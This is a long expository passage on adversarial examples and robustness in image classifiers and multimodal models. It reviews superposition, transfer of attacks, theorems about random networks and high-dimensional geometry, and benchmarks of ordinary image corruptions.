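Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not necessary. In their small classifiers, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the classes' directions were all perpendicular to each other, and accuracy under attack fell as they packed more classes into the same number of dimensions. But a network that had learned to add two whole numbers and take the remainder was vulnerable even though its features were perpendicular.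 The single-matrix classifiers of 2013 also had adversarial examples, although they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. When the ten classes had to pass through two values instead of ten, the network's clean accuracy fell from 81 to 54 percent, and its robustness fell relative to that accuracy. The image changes that fooled the narrowed networks moved the original transformer's logits in similar proportions but did not change the labels it assigned. The experiment therefore shows that adding superposition to a realistic network can cause fragility. How much of the usual fragility comes from superposition is still unknown.

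### Attacks that work on other networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even when the second network has a different design or was trained on different images. Any explanation of fragility has to account for this. Szegedy and colleagues measured this transfer with the three small networks they had trained on halves of the MNIST training set. The table gives the error on altered test digits.

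| Altered for | Distortion | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| 100-100-10, first half | enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| 123-456-10, first half | enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
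| 100-100-10, second half | enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools one network has only a modest effect on the others. When enlarged to 0.1, the same changes caused error rates of 96 to 98 percent in the other network trained on the same digits, and 22 to 50 percent when tested on networks trained on the other half of the digits. The pattern therefore depends partly on the particular training pictures, but networks trained on entirely separate pictures still share some of it. Nakkiran's ordinary attacks on ResNets transferred at rates of 52 and 82 percent under a stricter measure, which required the second network to give the same wrong label.

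Stevinson and colleagues tested how links between input features affect the transfer of attacks between small networks that represent seven classes in two dimensions. When the features were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 18 percent of attacks transferred. Linking the features in pairs raised this to 32 percent. When the links ran through all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 94 percent of attacks transferred. In the networks that compute remainders, no attack transferred between networks that had learned to use different frequencies.

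The fragile-features account most directly predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same kind of photographs will find the same features. It also predicts that a new network will learn nothing from altered pictures that do not transfer, as Nakkiran found. Ilyas and colleagues had already measured how well several network designs learned from relabelled pictures and how often attacks transferred to each design. They reported that Nakkiran's result fits the trend between these two measurements.

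Superposition predicts transfer only if the data lead different networks to similar arrangements of features. Tilting predicts little transfer if the tilt comes from random starting weights or from chance variation in one training set, so the errors shared by networks trained on separate halves of MNIST count against those versions. In Gao and colleagues' first theorem, the training pictures determine the whole matrix, so two networks that fit the same pictures would share all their adversarial examples, while two that fit different random pictures would have unrelated ones. Their two-class theorem allows transfer between networks trained on separate sets, because the underlying patterns are the same.

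### Where the accounts meet, and what would separate them

Tilting and feature compression are nearly the same measurement. Tanay and Griffin use the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining two class averages, and Gao and colleagues use the angle between the gradient and the line to the nearest picture of another class. In both cases, the cosine of the angle gives the size of the smallest successful change relative to the distance between the classes. The two groups explain the large angle differently.

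Fragile features can also produce a tilt. Suppose the pictures described by u and v now vary in both numbers, and both carry information about the class. The number u averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and v averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses u alone is right 84 percent of the time, while one that uses v alone is wrong less than once in a million pictures. The most accurate rule gives v 500 times as much weight as u, and a change of about 0.05 is then enough to move an average picture to the boundary. More training pictures would not remove this tilt, because the most accurate rule has it. Ilyas and colleagues analyse bell-shaped classes of this kind. They attribute the fragility to the classifier measuring distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while the attacker's L2 limit treats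 all directions alike.

The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when the fragility is removed. If it comes from overfitting, wrong labels or leftover starting weights, then more data, cleaner labels and smaller starting weights should make a network more robust without reducing its accuracy. If it comes from useful but fragile features, a robust network must discard real information about the label, so it should be less accurate. Gao and colleagues argue that a fragile feature may be one part of a larger robust one, like the component of the last pattern that their linear networks use, so a robust network should keep the fragile part and use the rest of the pattern as well. They also cite work by Ang Li and others (2023) in which networks trained on supposedly robust features remained highly fragile under stronger attacks, so filtering the training pictures is apparently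 not enough to make a network robust.

A test of whether superposition makes networks vulnerable would have to give a network room for all its features without changing which features it learns. If interference is the main cause, robustness should rise without a loss of accuracy. If the features themselves are fragile, an attacker could still change each of them directly, and the extra room would make little difference. Stevinson and colleagues could run such a test on their small classifiers because they knew what every feature was. For networks trained on photographs, researchers have only approximate lists of features from tools such as sparse autoencoders.

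## Whether networks of this form must be fragile

The claim that neural networks are bound to be fragile can mean three things. Networks built from layers of matrices may be fragile even before training, when their weights are random. Any classifier, neural or not, may be fragile if its inputs have thousands of dimensions. Or fragility may be a feature of the networks people have trained so far, which a better training method could avoid. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about random networks and high-dimensional spaces, but most of the evidence about trained networks comes from measurement.

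### Fragile before training

Take a network with k hidden ReLU units and a single output, whose sign is the label:

f(x) = (a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_kReLU(w_k·x)) / √k

Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The entries of each row wᵢ come from a bell curve with variance 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values, so every row has length about 1. The picture x has length √d, which makes a typical product wᵢ·x about 1 in size.

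In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step along the input gradient almost always changes the sign of f. The step has a length of about 1, which is 1/√d of the picture's length. The proof combines three estimates:

1. The output is of order 1. The sum has k terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about √k. Dividing by √k brings it back to about 1.
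2. The gradient does not vanish. It is the sum of the active units' rows, again with random signs and divided by √k. About half the units are active, so its length is about √½, or 0.7.
3. The gradient hardly changes during the step. A step of length 1 moves most of the products wᵢ·x only slightly, so few units switch on or off.

An output of about 0.7 that falls by 0.7 per unit of distance reaches zero after a distance of about 1. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, while a picture with every pixel value at 0.5 has a length of about 28. A distance of 1 therefore corresponds to an L2 change of about 0.5 in the pixel values, which is the standard limit on changes to images in that dataset.

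Bubeck and colleagues also tried this on 100 random networks of each design, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single step changed the sign every time. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, though deeper networks needed more inputs and units. For ReLU networks, the proof also works if one fixed pattern, the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, replaces the gradient. Adding or subtracting this pattern flips the label of almost any picture.

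### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

An earlier theorem, by Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham (2020), applied only when each layer was much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues removed that condition for two-layer networks, as long as the hidden layer was not exponentially wide. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then extended the result to any fixed number of layers.

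They also proved that extremely deep random networks are not fragile. Each random ReLU layer makes the vectors for different pictures point in more similar directions. Two perpendicular inputs, whose cosine is 0, have a cosine of about 0.32 after one wide layer and 0.49 after two. After enough layers, all the vectors point in almost the same direction, so the output has the same sign for every picture. This rules out adversarial examples but also makes the network useless as a classifier. The theorem needs at least d³ layers, about 29 billion for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't apply to practical networks, but it does show that stacking random matrices doesn't always produce fragility.

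Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear everywhere around the picture, but Montanari and Wu showed this only along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses. Their result settled an open question by showing that exponentially wide networks are no safer than merely wide ones.

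Convolutional networks took longer to analyse because their matrices repeat the same few weights. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used a symmetry argument. The weights in a random first layer are equally likely to point in any direction, so drawing a new network has the same effect as rotating the picture. The proof can therefore fix one network and consider many rotated pictures, nearly all of which lie close to the boundary between classes. With activation functions that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), only the first layer has to be random. But the theorem's bound on the size of the change depends on the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixel values. With three colour channels, the bound is larger than the picture itself, so the theorem is uninformative for raw photographs. It also gives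 no method for finding the change.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step about 1/√d of the picture's length is enough, where d again counts all the pixel values. They split each convolution into frequencies, as Sedghi and colleagues did to compute singular values, and showed that a random convolution is unlikely to have any large singular values. Their proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and they conjecture that it extends to ReLU. The proof also requires that the number of channels not grow too fast from layer to layer, and that it be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions in every layer, including the input, so three colour channels may be too few.

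### From random weights to trained ones

All these theorems generalise the fact that a single random row of weights puts the boundary close to the picture, because the row is unrelated to the picture. Training makes the rows match the pictures, which can move the boundary much further away, as in Tanay and Griffin's robust linear classifier.

A random network's labels also mean nothing, so changing one doesn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The theorems show that gradient descent starts from a fragile function and that any robustness in the trained network must come from training, but they don't rule out that training can produce it.

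Trained networks nevertheless have boundaries about as close to the pictures as networks with random weights do. DeepFool's first steps on ordinary ImageNet classifiers had a median L2 size of 0.1 to 0.2 and usually covered most of the distance to another label. The two-label formula for random weights gives about 0.5. The comparison is rough because having 1,000 labels puts more boundaries nearby, but it provides no evidence that ordinary training has pushed the boundaries far from the pictures.

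It is less clear whether the cause is also the same. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones. The image encoders that were measured departed from their local matrix within a third of a grey level, which suggests that trained networks don't. The existing proofs about trained two-layer networks are limited too. According to Montanari and Wu, one covers training sets of up to roughly √d pictures, which would be 55 for CIFAR-10.

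### Concentration of measure

Another group of theorems depends only on the geometry of high-dimensional space, not on the network. On the Earth's surface, 45 percent of the area lies more than a tenth of the planet's radius, or 637 kilometres, north of the equator. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, less than one part in seven million lies that far north. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/55 in size, including the one that measures height above the equator. Almost the whole sphere is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

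The equator divides the sphere into two hemispheres. By the isoperimetric inequality, if a set covers half the sphere, the region within a given distance of it is at least as large as the region within that distance of a hemisphere. So if a classifier labels no more than half the sphere "cat", the other labels cover at least half, and nearly every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point that isn't labelled "cat". The argument works for any classifier and any shape of boundary.

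The argument also works with mistakes in place of labels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of this sphere, a typical point is at most about 0.04 from a mistake, however the mistakes are arranged. Reducing the mistakes to one in a million only doubles that distance. But *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that concentration probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

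Pictures fill a cube, not a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for the cube. Choose a class whose label covers no more than half of it, and pick a picture of that class at random. The classifier either mislabels the picture already or can be fooled by a change of L2 size ε or less, with a probability of at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

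Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected the formula to this form. U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of pictures spread evenly over the cube. If the class consists of pure noise, U is 1, and changes of size 1 are enough for at least 99.3 percent of the pictures. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, although two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart.

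### What the inevitability theorems assume about pictures

Photographs are distributed very differently from evenly spread noise. At the standard L2 limit of 0.5, the formula gives a positive probability only if U is below about 7, so the pictures of a class would have to fill at least a seventh of the cube.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes fill. They fitted a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary, and calculated its volume. The box has zero volume unless there are more pictures than pixel values in each picture, so they made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. For food photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about exp(−0.82 × 3,072) of the cube, or one part in 10¹⁰⁹⁴. With a U that large, the theorem guarantees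 nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the distance between two random pictures. At 96 by 96 pixels, the 0.82 in the exponent rises to 2.27. Edited copies are a poor substitute for new photographs, so the exact volumes are unreliable, but no reasonable correction would bring them close to a seventh.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data put most of their probability into sets of very small volume. A picture is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region of images that the classifier gives the same label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume lies that far inside. For example, shaving 0.01 off every face of a cube with sides of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 10⁻²⁷ of its volume. Robustly classified pictures must lie within a similarly tiny fraction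 of the space. Real photographs are concentrated enough to do so, but the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check this for photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argued against blaming high dimension for fragility. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier then withstands L2 changes exactly b times as large. The L2 norm of each digit also grows by a factor of b, so the limit stays the same relative to the size of the image vector. Networks trained on perturbed digits followed this rule, tolerating changes twice as large each time the image width doubled. Networks trained without perturbations became more fragile as the images grew. Their training must be at fault, because a robust solution for the small digits is also available for the large ones.

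They then compared 56 by 56 images of digits, which have 3,136 pixel values each, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training on perturbed pictures. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are more varied than digits and therefore have a lower U, so even the best classifier can tolerate only smaller changes. That is plausible, but the experiment compares particular networks and can't establish the limit for all classifiers.

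A theorem about every classifier also applies to people, yet people still recognise the photographs that fool networks. This suggests that the theorems' assumptions fail for photographs at these sizes. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a brain and use it to search for the change most likely to fool a person. Simple classifiers on structured data show more clearly that high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier and the one for Nakkiran's black and white pictures both withstand changes of almost half the brightness range to every pixel value.

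### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network may need to be very large to be robust. Suppose a function with p adjustable numbers fits n training examples, each made of d numbers, with an error below the noise level in the labels. If the examples are spread out enough for concentration of measure to apply, the function's Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about nd adjustable numbers, although about n are enough to fit them at all.

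The proof starts from concentration, which makes a function with a low Lipschitz constant L take nearly the same value on almost all the examples. The chance that one fixed function of this kind matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p adjustable numbers can compute roughly exp(p) different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

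For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while an 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million learned numbers. For ImageNet, nd is about 200 billion, far more than the number of learned numbers in any classifier in common use. These figures take d to be the number of pixel values. If the right d is closer to 43, the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet, 56 million learned numbers would be enough, and ViT-Base has 86 million.

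The theorem gives only a necessary condition, so it does not prove that a large network will be smooth, or that gradient descent will find a smooth solution if one exists. It also depends on noise in the labels and on how the examples are distributed. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the assumption about the distribution and could prove only a bound of √(n/p), which does not include the dimension. For the 18-layer ResNet, this bound is about 0.07, too low to rule anything out. They also found that no function, whatever its size, can stay smooth once the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, but no collection of photographs comes close to that.

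Even a proof that L must be large would not explain why adversarial examples are so common or easy to find. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this depends on how the function behaves around each picture.

### How much of image space a trained network gives to one class

Salvatore and colleagues measured trained networks. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, and they argue that these manifolds are so large that every image is close to every class's manifold.

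To sample a region, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the class. After each step they clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and they stop when the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from fresh noise gives up to a million images. They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along their principal directions:

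(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If two directions have a variance of 1 and all others have none, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the second variance is 0.1, the ratio is 1.2, so weak directions add little to it. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In 20 dimensions, this is true for about one point in a million. With so few samples in so large a space, the neighbour method gives only a lower bound for the larger regions.

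| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, class region | Same, real pictures | Neighbour estimate, class region | Same, real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
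| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The first row shows the ordinary RobustBench network whose robust accuracy is zero. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give matching vectors to images and their captions, so it has no fixed list of classes. For CLIP, the region contains every image whose vector has a cosine of at least 0.6 with the vector for a phrase. This threshold is strict, since real photographs usually reach about 0.3 and white noise 0.25. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used a string of random letters instead of a phrase. Its region had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise to a person.

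The figure of 3,060 is less surprising given that the search starts from noise that already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. By the same formula, a million pictures of untouched noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. So the result mainly means that an ordinary network will classify almost any noise as a "cat" after a change too small to reduce the variety of the noise. This is a striking failure, but it is nearly the same fact as the closeness of the region, so it can't fully explain that closeness.

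The comparison with real pictures is also uneven. A person who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a slight change to any of the pixels, so the set of images that people would call a cat extends at least a little in all 3,072 directions. The estimates of 10 to 20 describe photographs of cats, which are only part of that set. People don't see cats in random noise, so a large gap surely exists, but these figures don't measure it.

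### Eighteen networks and the limits of a correlation

If large regions cause fragility, robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. The smaller regions were also further from noise images, with the average squared distance rising from nearly zero to about 600. Starting from real photographs gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

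The samples changed as well. In a network with 71.07 percent robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and a person could recognise the animals in the samples. Samples from nearly all the larger regions were only noise. Even in the most robust networks, the directions in which a region varied most lined up barely better than chance with the directions in which real photographs vary most.

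The relationship has exceptions. One network withstood attacks on 43.21 percent of the test pictures, though its region for frogs had a participation ratio of 3,016, almost that of pure noise. Its smallest region, for dogs, still had a ratio of 1,397. A network can therefore become much more robust before its regions shrink much.

The confidence threshold of 0.9 may account for part of the trend. Ordinary networks often give correctly labelled test pictures a probability of 0.95 or more, so the search can reach the threshold easily. Robust networks usually give 0.6 to 0.7, so the search has to find images that they classify more confidently than typical photographs. This requires changing the noise more, which alone could increase the distance and reduce the variety of the samples. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that hide their gradients, and their search failed for one class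 in each of two networks.

None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have smaller regions. Training on perturbed pictures, the usual way to make a network robust, could shrink the regions and also move the boundaries away from photographs, without one causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues support a causal link with a calculation that treats each region as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, fourteen times the standard limit, so these ellipsoids would not produce adversarial examples with changes as small as those that fool real networks.

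Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't be robust unless its regions have about as few dimensions as people's. Tanay and Griffin's classifier is a counterexample to this general rule. It assigns half of all possible 10,000-pixel images to each class, so both regions extend in every direction, and most random noise lies close to the boundary. The classifier is still robust on the pictures it has to classify, because they all lie far from that boundary. Large regions make a classifier give confident labels to noise, but they make it fragile only if the boundary is also close to those pictures.

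## Noise, blur, shifts and the record of current vision models

An attacker tailors a perturbation to one network's matrices to raise its loss. Fog, camera shake and file compression also change pixel values, but without regard to the loss, and often by far more than an attacker does. A network's robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on foggy, blurred or compressed images.

### What ordinary changes do to the pixel vector

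The example here is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels that is dark grey (0.2) on the left and light grey (0.8) on the right, with a sharp vertical edge down the middle.

| Change to the picture | Largest change to one value | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 | about 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Brightening by 0.05 | 0.05 | 19.4 |
| Slight horizontal blur | 0.15 | 5.5 |
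| Shift by one pixel | 0.6 | 15.6 |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.6 | about 14 |

The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 0.016, so the whole change has an L2 size of at most 6.1. Moving the picture by one pixel changes 672 values by 0.6 each, yet few people would notice.

Noise adds an unrelated number to every value, and its effects on a score mostly cancel. Blur replaces each value with an average of its surroundings. The blur in the table adds half of the pixel's own value to a quarter of each horizontal neighbour's. This is a convolution, so its singular values show what it removes. Uniform brightness passes through unchanged, vertical stripes two pixels wide lose half their strength, and vertical stripes one pixel wide vanish, so no later layer can recover them.

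JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. Like blur, this removes fine detail, and it can also leave visible edges between blocks.

A shift moves the pixel values to new places in the vector. How much this changes the vector depends on the picture. A blank wall gives the same vector as before, but a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes changes at every position. A rotation by one degree leaves the centre in place and moves the middle of each side by almost two pixels. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the software averages neighbouring values, which blurs the picture slightly.

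### How subsampling turns a shift into a different answer

When an image shifts, the outputs of a convolution shift with it, and averaging over all positions discards their location. A network built from these two steps should therefore give the shifted image the same scores, apart from effects at the edges. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) attribute the failure of this argument to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some of its outputs, such as every second one.

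Suppose a detector responds at a single position, giving the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Counting from zero, the even positions hold 0, 1 and 0, which sum to 1. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The detector still responds to the object, but the even positions now sum to 0, so the next layer receives nothing.

Blurring the row before subsampling solves the problem. With the same weights (¼, ½, ¼), the two rows become (0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0), and the even positions sum to ½ in both. This is an instance of the sampling theorem, by which a signal survives subsampling only if it contains no detail too fine for the remaining positions to capture. In a deep network, blurring only partly solves the problem, because each ReLU creates new fine detail.

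Subsampling factors also multiply from layer to layer. The 18-layer ResNet halves its grid five times, for a total factor of 32, so the argument for identical scores holds only when the picture moves by a multiple of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one shift in 1,024. For InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss also tested, the factor is 60 and the proportion is one in 3,600.

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, shifting the crop of each photograph by one pixel changed the top label from one trained copy of ResNet-50 for 14 percent of the pictures, and from another copy for 6 percent. When the photographs were first shrunk and placed on a black background, moving them by one pixel changed the top label for 29 and 20 percent. The test did not include a search for the most harmful shift.

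Petrini and colleagues object that such tests either crop the picture or produce pictures unlike the training set. Their own test keeps the frame fixed and stretches the picture slightly, which good networks tolerated well relative to noise. Azulay and Weiss partly agree with the objection, arguing that training on shifted copies teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training pictures. The moved-window figures are probably the better guide to ordinary photographs, because that test is closer to normal use.

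A vision transformer subsamples at its first step, when it cuts the picture into patches. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40 percent of test pictures in leading models, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2, though such a change doesn't always alter the label. Networks designed to ignore shifts that wrap around at the edges still failed on 11 percent of pictures under realistic shifts, which bring new content into view. Shifman and Weiss's method reduced the failures of leading models to below 5 percent and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The redesigned transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) also withstood realistic shifts better than several standard designs.

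### The standard corruption benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of ordinary damage. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test pictures, each at five levels of severity:

- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
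- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression)

For each corruption, the score adds up a network's error rates over the five levels and divides the total by AlexNet's:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Unlike robust accuracy, mCE averages over changes chosen without regard to the network.

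ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. On clean images it made 55 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's, so its advantage was smaller on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost to the corruptions, by subtracting its clean error before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, although a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. They concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the progress since AlexNet. Some larger designs improved on both measures, and a ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2.

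A companion test, ImageNet-P, changes a picture gradually over about 30 frames and counts how often the predicted label flips. When the picture slowly changed size, a ResNet-18's label changed between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence can fail against attacks and still make a network more resistant to ordinary changes. Attackers had already defeated a defence called adversarial logit pairing, but it reduced label flips by 41 percent on a version of ImageNet-P with small pictures.

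### Recent image encoders

Scores on ImageNet-C now depend on more than clean accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large encoders by freezing each one and training only a linear classifier on ImageNet. Lower scores are again better in the last column.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
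| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean pictures but less accurate on damaged ones. DINOv3 and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and the other three learned from pictures with text. This may partly explain the difference, but the encoders also differ in size and training data.

A network may also score well because it saw similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how a network handles unfamiliar distortions. They designed six distortions that rarely occur online and sorted the pictures into 16 broad classes. The table gives the accuracy of a very large vision transformer, trained on two billion captioned web pictures and then on ImageNet, before and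 after extra training on these distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Alternating light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted pictures still contain enough information for a network to classify most of them, so the low scores in the middle column are mostly due to networks failing to use that information. But the distortions are severe at the higher levels, and the results don't measure the effect of invisible changes.

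### Multimodal models on damaged pictures

A multimodal model passes a picture through an encoder and gives the result to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested such models under 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. The figures below are for 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the picture.

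| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with no picture | Largest drop, in points | Largest drop at low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 40.2% | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 29.4 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 42.1% | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 32.1 | 10.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 40.0% | 33.9 | 6.3 |

In the worst case, Molmo2-8B lost 33.9 of the 48.4 points it had gained from having the picture. Such large losses are rare, and most mild corruptions lowered the score by a point or less. Larger models were not clearly more robust, since the largest drop was smaller for the Qwen model with 4 billion learned numbers than for the one with 30 billion.

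How bad a corrupted image looks is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's score. Severe darkening lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are weak on changes of position and resampling but handle brightness changes and compression much better.

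*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) found a similar mismatch on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. A multimodal model answered 60.5 percent correctly at the strongest level of overexposure but 56.8 percent at the weakest. It scored lowest, 55.3 percent, under the strongest Gaussian blur.

Some of the damage begins in the encoder. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and others in which common corruptions drew CLIP's vectors for different classes closer together, especially when the corruption was severe. Tu and others studied 84 CLIP models and found that the encoder's design strongly affects its sensitivity to blur. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA, an open multimodal model, using an encoder trained to resist deliberately chosen perturbations. LLaVA described a picture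 as a table with a vase of flowers under the lightest glass blur, but as a window with a reflection of a person under the heaviest.

Tests of commercial models are harder to interpret. *BRUCE* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on damaged scientific pictures. On one set of chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 answered 21.7 percent correctly with clean pictures, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered none. Claude's score could not fall when the pictures were damaged, so that set can't measure its robustness.

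### Chosen perturbations at larger scale

Training on billions of web images exposes a model to blur and compression, but hardly ever to perturbations computed from its own gradient. Christian Schlarmann and others reported in 2024 that changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CLIP encoder almost to zero. Many multimodal models use encoders like this to process images. The result fits the finding that CLIP's class regions extend in nearly every direction of pixel space.

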